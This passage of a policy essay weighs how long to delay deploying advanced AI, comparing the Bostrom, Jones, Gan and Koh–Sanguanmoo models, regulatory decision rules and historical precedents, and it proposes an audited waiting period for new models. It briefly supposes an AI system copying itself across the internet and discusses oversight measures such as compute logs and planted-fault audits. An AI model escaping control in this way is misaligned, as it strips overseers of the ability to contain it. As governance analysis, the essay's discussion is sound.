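The best date also differs from person to person. Under the simplified rule with r at 0.1 and a 50% risk, someone with ten years left should want an immediate launch, while a child with 80 years left should want to wait 15 years. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a government that gives extra weight to the worst off should hurry. He rejects the view that a person who reaches about 70 has already had a full life and gains little from more years, which would support the opposite conclusion.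 He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

He also doubts that safety research will progress at a steady rate. He expects weeks or months of very fast progress once researchers can study the advanced system itself, then about a year of fairly fast progress, and slower gains after that. Suppose that the risk is 20% when the system is ready, and that r is 1 for the next six months and 0.1 afterwards. During those six months, the rule is to wait until the risk falls to 2.4%. The risk is still 12% when the six months end, but r then drops to 0.1, and at that rate any risk below 20% is low enough to launch. The best pause therefore lasts six months, until the fast progress ends.

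This is why he advises developing advanced AI quickly and then pausing briefly before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios it is even best to speed up development to reach the productive period sooner. But Bostrom writes that the leading company is only a few months ahead of its competitors, while the best pauses in his models often last for months or a few years. A company that paused alone might be overtaken.

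Basing the launch decision on safety tests can work better than fixing a date in advance. In another of his models, the decision depends on a series of tests, and a system fails each one with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. Such tests are good at exposing very dangerous systems. If an observer thinks that a system's risk is equally likely to be 10% or 80%, a single pass raises her confidence in the lower figure to 82%. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 20%, a pass raises that confidence only to 53%.

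### Economic growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones studied how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster economic growth. In his model, as Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

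A one-off gamble with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that people value a year of life at five times what they spend in a year, and that AI will make everyone permanently richer unless it kills them all. The highest risk they should accept is

1 − (value of a year of life now ÷ value of a year of life when richer)

| How fast extra consumption loses value | Acceptable risk for 10 times the income | For 1,000 times the income |
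|---|---|---|
| Each doubling of income adds the same benefit | 32% | 58% |
| Each doubling adds half as much as the one before | 15% | 17% |

In the second row, no amount of money could justify a risk above 17%, because someone who already has everything she wants gains little from more. An extra year of life, however, can be as good as the one before it. If AI also doubled everyone's lifespan, the acceptable risk for ten times the income would rise from 15% to 58%. In Jones's model, too, people should tolerate far more risk if AI also reduces mortality. So the economic case for taking a large risk also depends mainly on medicine.

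### A cap on danger and a limit on delay

Gan's model concerns regulators who want to make two promises at once. They want to cap the danger in any month, and they want to limit how late each new level of AI arrives, so that a rival does not catch up. A laboratory in the model divides a growing supply of computing power between serving customers, making its AI more capable and safety research. The monthly danger of catastrophe is

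(danger of operating the current model + danger of advancing × speed) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the danger. When the laboratory slows down, it spreads the danger of advancing over more months without reducing the total, and exposes people to each model for longer. A slowdown therefore helps only if the laboratory learns enough about safety in the extra time. In one of Gan's examples, a regulator slows development by requiring that minimum shares of computing power go to customers and safety research. If the safety research is useless, the rule raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

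In the main scenario, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at almost everything. The risk of catastrophe during that transition is 75%. The regulator caps the combined risk from three companies at 4.9% a month and allows a delay of at most 12 months.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous to meet the cap, so researchers have to halve the danger 5.8 times. If they have all the computing power and are as productive as the scenario assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes about 17 months, which fits within the 30 available. If they are half as productive, it takes 34 months, and no rule can meet both the cap and the 30-month deadline. Meeting both might be possible if productivity is at least 57% of the assumed level, but at that minimum no computing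 power is left for developing the AI.

Gan found a plan that works at 69%. The laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research for the first year, then follows the original development schedule one year late. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so development needs an eighth of the total instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. Customers get nothing until month 30. They lose all the services they would have had in the first two years and 13% of the value of the first five years' services.

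The plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. The 8% is for research at 69% of the assumed productivity, while the 75% is for research at full productivity, where the plan would leave a risk of only 2%. Within the model, the comparison therefore understates how much the plan helps. The cap alone would not guarantee so low a risk, since a danger of 4.9% in each of 30 months would add up to a 77% risk. The plan does better because the danger stays well below the cap for most of that time.

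### Where the inputs come from

The scenario's main numbers are forecasters' judgements. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75% risk and the estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up. It also judged that a system of government risk limits would reduce the risk to about 40%. Gan treated that system as a 12-month pause and calculated that a month of safety research at the usual level of effort would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger to produce that reduction.

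The assumed productivity of safety research is therefore derived from a forecast, and a different forecast would have changed the conclusion. If the forecasters had expected the limits to leave a 60% risk instead of 40%, the same calculation would make safety research less than half as productive, and no rule could meet both the cap and the deadline. Gan says that the numbers are judgements and cites much lower estimates, including surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk of catastrophe at 5% to 10%.

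In the simplified timing rule, Gan's productivity figure of 8.3% a month is an r of about 1.03 a year. If the risk starts at 75%, people should then wait about 3.3 years. That is more than three times the 12 months Gan's regulator can allow, even though the rule counts only people now alive and uses Bostrom's high death rate. On these forecasts, the rival is the main obstacle to a longer pause, but neither model includes the rival's decisions. If the rival also agreed to wait, the 12-month limit would no longer apply.

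The two models also imply different times for a pause. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause at the very start, with research computing moved to safety, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. This holds even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. A later pause is clearly better only if researchers also lose half of what they learned from the early models as AI advances. In that case, starting after about nine months is best, and the risk falls to 27% instead of 30%. At full speed, the danger passes the monthly cap soon after month 13, so a regulator who waits much longer has already broken the first promise.

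Bostrom's case for a late pause depends on a much larger burst of progress once the final system exists. Researchers could reconcile the two views by finding out how well safety methods developed on one generation of AI work on the next. Laboratories could study this now by applying old methods unchanged to new models, although success across one generation would not prove that they would work on a superintelligence.

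### Future generations and consent

Including future generations changes the answer more than any of Bostrom's adjustments. If what matters most is that humanity survives, individual deaths during the wait matter little, and the main drawback of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first. The simplified rule still works if m stands for that danger. With Carlsmith's rough figure of 0.1% a year and a starting risk of 50%, the wait is about 39 years when r is 0.1 and 11 years when r is 0.5. When r is 0.01, it is about 170 years, whereas Bostrom's assumptions lead to an immediate launch. Bostrom notes that his earlier work showed very long delays could be best from this point of view.

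The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks it was irresponsible of Bostrom to publish one half of his analysis and postpone the other. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way to disown reckless conclusions by saying that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström also worries that policymakers will take Bostrom's paper literally.

Bostrom has told critics that he does not consider this moral view correct on its own, but that it may be part of a better one and so is worth examining. He has also argued that governments act more as if they served their living citizens than as if they served all future generations equally. That is probably true of most budgets, but a government can give future people a small weight and still refuse to risk there being no future people. Bostrom writes in the paper that the analysis "does not on its own imply support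 for any particular policy prescriptions", and he lists 14 ways a pause could backfire, most of which his formulas leave out. Still, the paper's conclusion includes a practical slogan, which is easier to remember than these exclusions.

Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that might kill everyone. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't explain how anyone would hold such a vote, or what the majority would owe to the people it outvoted. But a surgeon who correctly calculates that an operation is worthwhile still has to ask the patient, so the objection stands even if every number in Bostrom's model is right.

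Häggström also doubts that people want what the model assumes they want. He guesses that the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of dying in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, though a seriously ill person might answer differently. Bostrom does consider people who care about their relatives. He argues that grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake, so the two preferences roughly cancel out. This argument leaves out people who care about descendants not yet born or who want humanity to continue.

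### Cures and precise answers

Critics can also accept Bostrom's moral view but doubt his medical assumptions. If a successful launch raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60 instead of 1,400, his formula would roughly double the wait, to about 20 years, when r is 0.1 and the starting risk is 50%. Ordinary medical research could also find some of the cures. If it reduced the death rate by 90%, the simplified rule would extend the wait from 9 years to 30. Bostrom agrees that effective treatments for ageing would justify a longer delay, but he treats them as a separate scenario and doesn't estimate how likely they are. A full comparison would include that probability, because medicine could improve during the delay.

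He also assumes that the benefits reach everyone. If only a tenth of people could get the new treatments, the average gain might still be large, but most people would be taking the risk for others' benefit. In the models, death is also the worst possible outcome. Someone who fears that a government or a badly designed AI could make life worse than death should accept less risk than the formulas allow.

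A wait of 9.4 years is only a rough estimate, because it comes from guesses about the starting risk and safety research and from a death rate that is too high for the near future. Comparisons within a model are more reliable than the dates it produces, because they hold over a wide range of guesses. For example, when safety progress is fast, every wait in Bostrom's table is under five years, even from a starting risk of 95%.

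Two people can use this model to find out why they disagree. If one wants to launch now and the other wants to wait ten years, each can write down a starting risk, a value for r and a list of whose lives count. They may find that they agree about the danger and disagree only about whether future generations count, which no experiment will settle. If they differ about r instead, they could ask a laboratory to publish safety test results for several successive AI models and see whether they improve at close to the rate either person assumed.

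## How a regulator can decide without seeing the alternative

The models of delay depend on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, and nobody has measured that rate. A regulator can't wait for the measurement, so she has to act on a guess or find a decision rule that needs fewer guesses.

### Three rules and one example

Suppose a technology is either safe or dangerous, and the regulator must permit or restrict it before anyone knows which. Restricting a safe technology deprives the public of 10 units of benefit, and permitting a dangerous one causes 90 units of harm. The table shows her regret, which is the gap between the result of her choice and the best result she could have had.

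| Choice | Technology is safe | Technology is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | 0 | 90 |
| Restrict completely | 10 | 0 |
| Restrict 90% of the activity | 9 | 9 |

A regulator who uses expected value needs p, the chance that the technology is dangerous. Permitting loses 90 × p on average, and restricting loses 10 × (1 − p), so she should restrict if p is above 10% and permit if it is below. This method makes full use of what she knows. But if one expert puts the danger at 5% and another at 20%, she would permit on the first estimate and restrict on the second, and both may be guesses. The danger may also depend on her decision. Amodei argues that careful companies can reduce the chance of disaster from AI, so it isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll.

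A regulator who uses minimax regret doesn't need to know p, the chance of danger. She compares the most she could lose with each choice, 90 by permitting and 10 by restricting, and picks the choice with the smaller loss. She would therefore restrict even if p were 1 in 1,000, when restricting loses about 10 on average and permitting loses 0.09. Her decision also depends on which outcomes she puts in the table. If patients persuade her that a safe version would bring cures worth 200, she would permit it instead. This gives people who want to influence her an incentive to describe the most extreme outcome they can.

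The economist Charles Manski recommends restricting only part of the activity. If the regulator restricts a share d, she loses 10 × d if the technology is safe and 90 × (1 − d) if it is dangerous. Her largest possible loss is smallest when the two are equal, at d = 90%. She then loses 9 either way, only slightly less than the 10 she risks with a complete restriction. She benefits more from being able to observe the 10% still in use and change the share as she learns. In 2009 Manski proposed that the FDA let companies sell limited quantities of a promising drug during long trials and adjust the limits as results came in.

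Manski's mixture works for drugs because treating a tenth of the patients causes about a tenth of the injuries. It fails if one deployment can harm everyone. If a single AI system could copy itself across the internet, the permitted 10% could cause the full 90 units of damage, and the regulator would have given up most of the benefit for no protection. Intermediate cases can be nearly as bad. Suppose ten companies want to run a system and that, if the technology is dangerous, each has a 30% chance of causing the disaster. The average loss is then about 87 if all ten are licensed and 27 if only one is, which is three times the 9 given by the simple calculation. A regulator who wants to keep her worst average loss small should then restrict the technology completely.

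### Precaution and its own risks

In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This form of the precautionary principle does little more than stop governments from using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Under stronger forms, regulators must forbid an activity until someone shows that it is safe.

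The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form forbids everything, because restrictions carry risks too. A government that closes reactors as a precaution may burn more coal, and one that holds back a drug leaves patients with the disease. In the example, a regulator forbidden to do anything that could cause harm can neither permit the technology nor restrict it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers, usually new and vivid ones, and overlook the rest.

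In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein defends a narrower version of the precautionary principle. Regulators can sensibly guard against the worst case when it would be catastrophic and they cannot say how likely it is, as long as they also count the losses the precaution would cause. Giving up 10 to avoid a possible loss of 90 fits this version well, but giving up 80 would need better evidence.

But with AI, people on both sides claim to be preventing a catastrophe. Supporters of a halt fear losing control of AI, while some opponents fear that a dictatorship will build it first. A regulator can't guard against both worst cases by halting, so she again needs some opinion about which is more likely.

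### Burden of proof and the present state of things

People debating a moratorium often end up arguing about who has to prove their case. Some opponents point out that governments don't pause most technologies, so anyone who wants a pause should show that its benefits clearly exceed its harms. Others reply that a regulator should act whenever the expected benefits exceed the expected harms, even slightly.

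In the example, a presumption for or against the technology can lead a regulator to the choice with the larger average loss. If the chance of danger is 30%, a regulator who demands proof that danger is more likely than not will permit the technology and lose 27 on average, compared with 7 from restricting it. If the chance is 5%, a regulator who requires developers to prove that it is below 1% will restrict the technology and lose 9.5 on average, compared with 4.5 from permitting it.

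Cost-benefit estimates can leave out a ban's indirect harms, such as discouraging other researchers. People who defend a presumption against bans therefore argue that nobody should trust an estimate that barely favours a ban. The omission is a good reason to correct the estimate, but a weaker reason for a fixed presumption, because estimates can also leave out harms from the technology. The historical evidence for the presumption is also skewed, because people remember the technologies that succeeded, while those that governments abandoned early left few records.

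It helps to separate who must produce the evidence from who loses if it is inconclusive. Developers should usually produce it, because they can test their own products more cheaply than anyone else. The American drug law of 1962 gave drug makers that duty. Who should lose if the evidence is inconclusive depends on the stakes, as does the 10% threshold.

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to check whether someone favours the status quo without a reason. They asked anyone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, such as human intelligence, to consider whether reducing it would also be bad. Someone who opposes both changes should explain why the present level is about right. If she can't, she may be attached to what she is used to.

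Someone who opposes slowing AI by a year can ask whether she would welcome speeding it up by a year. If not, she has to explain why the current pace, which depends on chip supply and investors' mood, is close to the best one. The pace is also changing, and at Anthropic it has roughly doubled, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anyone who was content with the earlier pace but objects to a rule restoring it needs a reason, which might be faster progress in China or better safety tools. This test can reveal that an argument is missing, but not whether the pace should rise or fall.

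### Keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions such as whether to build on wild land. An owner who leaves the land alone this year can still build next year, but she can't restore a wilderness after paving it. If she expects to learn more about what the land is worth, she should sometimes wait even when building looks better on today's evidence. Economists call the advantage of keeping the choice open "option value".

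Whether option value favours waiting depends on how people learn. If the chance of danger in the earlier example is 8%, expected value favours permission. A full release can't be undone, but the regulator can stop a small trial. A year's delay loses 2 if the technology is safe.

| Choice | Average loss if time alone reveals the danger | Average loss if only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Permit everything now | 7.2 | 7.2 |
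| Restrict for good | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 1.8 | 9.0 |
| Permit 5% for a year, then decide | 2.1 | 2.1 |

If scientists will discover the danger anyway, waiting is best. If only use can reveal it, the regulator learns nothing by waiting a year, and she should run the trial. But the case for the trial assumes that it can do only 5% of the damage that full use could. If the trial could do all of that damage, its average loss would be 8.9, and she would do better to permit the technology outright, or to ban it if the chance of danger were above 10%.

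Restrictions can be irreversible too, as when Germany dismantled its reactors. Option value then favours a version that is easier to lift.

### Models of gradual adoption

Economists have built these ideas into models of how fast an economy should adopt a new technology. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models industries that can switch one at a time to a better technology that may turn out to be harmful. Society learns about the danger over time, and an industry that has switched may be unable to switch back. In the model, adoption should usually start slowly and then accelerate as the absence of a disaster makes harm less likely.

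Acemoglu and Lensman also found that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. A rough calculation shows why. An industry that adopts a year early gains one extra year of benefits, but it may then be stuck with a harmful technology. If the damage starts at 1 unit a year and grows by 5% a year, it totals 33 units over 20 years. At 20% growth, it totals 187 units. They add that a uniform rule for every industry helps but is generally not enough, presumably because a fault in a power grid does more harm than one in a recipe app.

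Gans (2024), an economist at the University of Toronto, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by assuming that people learn about harms mainly through use. Faster adoption then brings the harms to light sooner, and the case for it is stronger if society can reverse course. Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024) gives a formula for how much a period of harmless use should reassure people:

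chance of harm afterwards = μ(1 − I) ÷ [μ(1 − I) + (1 − μ)]

Here μ is the chance of harm beforehand and I is the share of the economy that uses the technology. If μ is 30%, a period with no observed harm lowers the chance to 28% when a tenth of the economy takes part, to 18% when half does, and to zero when everyone does. A small trial is therefore very informative if harm appears but gives little reassurance if none does. The formula also assumes that one period of full use reveals every harm. Gans's examples of CFCs and leaded petrol don't fit that assumption well, because companies sold both for decades before governments restricted them.

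Gans concludes that bans can do a lot of harm and that liability often works better, because a company that expects to pay for damage will take even uncertain harms into account. He also finds that more research into a possibly harmful technology can be better, because it can raise the benefits above the harm. But his main model assumes that the harm is at most twice the gain from one step of technical progress, so two steps are enough to make up for it. No amount of progress would make up for human extinction, and no company could pay for it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants to keep existing liability alongside new rules.

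*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both by waiting and by using the technology. A company decides how far to scale the technology up at each date and can't scale it back down. The company knows at least as much about the danger as the regulator does, but it may gain more than the public from success or suffer less from failure. The regulator works out the path she would choose with the information she has, then makes that path a limit. She moves the limit as evidence arrives and doesn't penalise the company for any choice below it.

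The limit works because the regulator can interpret caution more easily than haste. A company that goes slower than the limit probably has bad news, and since it is more willing than the public to take risks, the public would want to slow down too. A company that wants to go faster may have good news or may just be reckless, and she can't tell which. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that with this rule the public does at least as well as if the regulator had controlled the technology herself, whatever the company secretly knows. Of the rules with that guarantee, it is the only one she would never have a reason to abandon partway. If she did have a reason, companies might push ahead in the hope that she would relent. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), favoured a fixed tax on research up to a hard quota.

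The guarantee protects the public when a company hides information, but not when the regulator makes errors of her own. To set the limit, she must still estimate the probability of danger and assign a value to each outcome. The model also contains only one company, so no rival can overtake it. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limit should be or who should enforce it. They think the 2023 letter calling for a pause now looks premature, since further scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. But this judges the letter by an outcome its signatories could not have known.

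### Too early or too late

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that governments can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and households depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, for example, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that are easy to correct over decisions based on long-range forecasts.

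Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, sees the same dilemma in AI. Early rules may be badly designed, but waiting for a mature science of AI risk could take decades. He suggests that companies adopt rough safety commitments now and revise them often, much as they release and improve their products. However, a company under commercial pressure may weaken its commitments. Frequent revision also makes it hard to tell whether an earlier version worked, unless someone has planned in advance how to find out.

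### Restrictions designed to produce evidence

Lawmakers can write a restriction so that people will know more about its effects in a few years, most simply by recording predictions first. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson compared regulators' forecasts for 28 rules with later assessments of the rules' costs. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3. This was often because a rule had changed less than expected, so the forecasts of benefits may have been too high as well. People who want a rule to pass also often write its forecast. Since a vague promise such as "improved safety" can't be proved wrong, a useful prediction needs a number, a date and a baseline.

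An expiry date on a ban forces lawmakers to reconsider it. In 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops, and the government paid for research to inform the next decision. In 2012 the researchers reported finding no evidence of harm to health or the environment. Parliament still repeatedly renewed the ban, perhaps partly because the research also suggested that Swiss farmers would gain little from the crops.

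A ban can also expire too soon. The American ban on certain semi-automatic rifles and large ammunition magazines ended in 2004 after ten years. An evaluation for the Justice Department that year said it was too early for a firm verdict, partly because the law had let people keep and sell millions of older magazines. The ban's opponents in Congress only had to prevent a vote on renewal. Lawmakers should therefore set an expiry date that falls after the evidence is likely to arrive, and say beforehand what evidence would justify renewal.

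Stated conditions make it harder to renew or relax a rule out of habit. In 2012 Britain allowed companies to resume fracking, the cracking of underground rock to release gas, if they paused whenever a tremor reached magnitude 0.5. Cuadrilla had to pause several times at a site in Lancashire in 2018. In August 2019 its work there caused a tremor of magnitude 2.9, and the government halted fracking in England that November, after a study found that nobody could reliably predict the size of such tremors. The condition produced useful data, but the largest tremor came days after pumping stopped, too late for a pause to prevent it. Companies can also cheat on a measured threshold. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests.

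Regulators can apply or lift a rule in some cases first and compare the results. American regulators long limited short selling, a way of betting that a share's price will fall. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission suspended one of these limits for about a thousand shares, roughly every third one on a ranked list, and kept it for the others. The exempt shares did not suffer much, and the commission abolished the limit in 2007. After the crash of 2008 many people blamed that decision, and in 2010 the commission introduced a milder limit. The trial was a fair comparison, but it took place in calm years and could not show what would happen in a panic.

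Exemptions can preserve the most valuable work during a halt. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. This stopped 21 projects, but NIH exempted ten of them during the three-year halt, five on influenza and five on MERS. However, officials exempt projects that seem especially safe or useful, so a regulator can learn little from their results about the projects that stay blocked. If exemptions cover half of the work, the restriction may also protect people much less than they think.

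Finally, a law can require an independent review. Australia banned the cloning of human embryos for research in 2002 and required a review within three years. In 2005 a committee led by a retired judge, John Lockhart, recommended allowing licensed researchers to do it, and Parliament changed the law the next year over the prime minister's objections. The review reopened a question that his government might have preferred not to revisit. But governments choose the reviewers, and reviewers can only assess evidence that somebody has collected. Lockhart's committee had no Australian cloning research to examine, so it relied on foreign work, public submissions and moral argument.

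### A waiting period for new AI models

Lawmakers could build all of this into Amodei's proposed rule that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. Some critics think this is far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. A ban would protect people better if the danger is real and the ban holds, but they would learn more from a waiting period, because companies would keep building models that others could study.

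Congress should first ask for written predictions of how much the wait will delay progress and what problems it will uncover. Lifland has already forecast that the wait would delay fully automated AI research by about two months. Such forecasts are useful because events can prove them wrong. Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

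Nobody could check Lifland's two-month figure by watching the overall pace of progress. METR thinks the true increase in Anthropic's pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if they include other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A rule that set Anthropic back two months a year would reduce its progress by about a sixth, from 2.0 to 1.7 times the old pace, which is too small a change to detect given this uncertainty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

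A randomised trial would better measure how much research is lost during a waiting period. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people tried to make a training program run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 did as well after about 4.4 hours as the others did after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If all research slowed in that proportion when staff had to use the older model, a 60-day wait would yield 33 days' worth of work and lose 27. The real loss is probably smaller, since much AI research consists of waiting for experiments to run, and the pilot covered only one task. But evaluators could repeat the trial with several tasks at the start of every waiting period. The results would be much more reliable than staff estimates. Infobae reports that Anthropic employees in informal polls put their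 own speed-up as high as 12 times, which METR considered very weak evidence.

To measure the benefit of a 90-day wait, evaluators could record each serious fault they find in the new model and the day they find it. The wait is too long if they find most faults in the first month and almost none after the second, and too short if they are still finding them steadily on day 90. The law could state both conditions in advance.

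Evaluators who count faults also need to estimate how many remain. They could do this if a separate team planted known faults first. Suppose that team plants 20, and the evaluators find 15 of those and 30 real ones. They have found three-quarters of the planted faults, so there are probably about 40 real ones, 10 of them not yet found. This works only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as the real ones. It would still give the public a rough idea of how many faults the company had missed, which Anthropic's count of 18,000 repairs did not.

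Under Carlsmith's rule, a two-month delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by somewhere between 0.02 and 0.17 percentage points. Even with good figures for cost and faults, evaluators would have to judge whether the faults they found could plausibly have contributed that much to the risk. They could start with how many of the faults would have passed into the successor, and whether the company changed its plans because of them.

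Companies might game the definition of "much more capable". If the wait applied to any model that gained 10 points on some test, a company could release three models that each gained four points. The agency could prevent this by counting all gains since the last wait and choosing its tests after the company submits the model. A definition without numbers would cause a different problem. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had probably already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Risk reports are no easier to police, as Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has written one safety framework to comply with California's law and another for its own use.

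Safety work would be exempt from the wait, but Tech Trenches objects that under Anthropic's voluntary version the company decides what counts. Safety work is hard to separate from capability work, since a tool that finds errors in training data may make the next model both safer and more capable. Evaluators could inspect a random sample of exempt projects and record which results the company later uses to train the next model. They would also need computer logs, because *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* says that to enforce a delay like this one, a regulator has to observe which model the company's capability researchers are using.

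To learn which waiting period works best, an agency could randomly assign each new model to wait 60 or 90 days, then compare the faults and delays. Other periods are possible. Anthropic may lengthen its 14-day wait over time, according to The Straits Times, and the AI Futures Project uses nine months as an example. With perhaps ten such models a year, the agency would detect only large differences. The shorter wait would also carry a risk, because one dangerous model could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If early tests look alarming, the agency should extend the wait, even though this would make the comparison less reliable.

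The law could expire after three years, by which time perhaps thirty models would have passed through it. If Congress did not renew it, the wait could fall to 14 days instead of zero, so that opponents could not remove all protection by blocking a vote. An independent reviewer would report six months before the law expires, and would need stronger rights than METR had in its study of Anthropic. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it would have given competitors a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a fair reason to keep the details from the public, but the law could require companies to show them in confidence to the reviewer and to a second team that checks the reviewer's conclusions.
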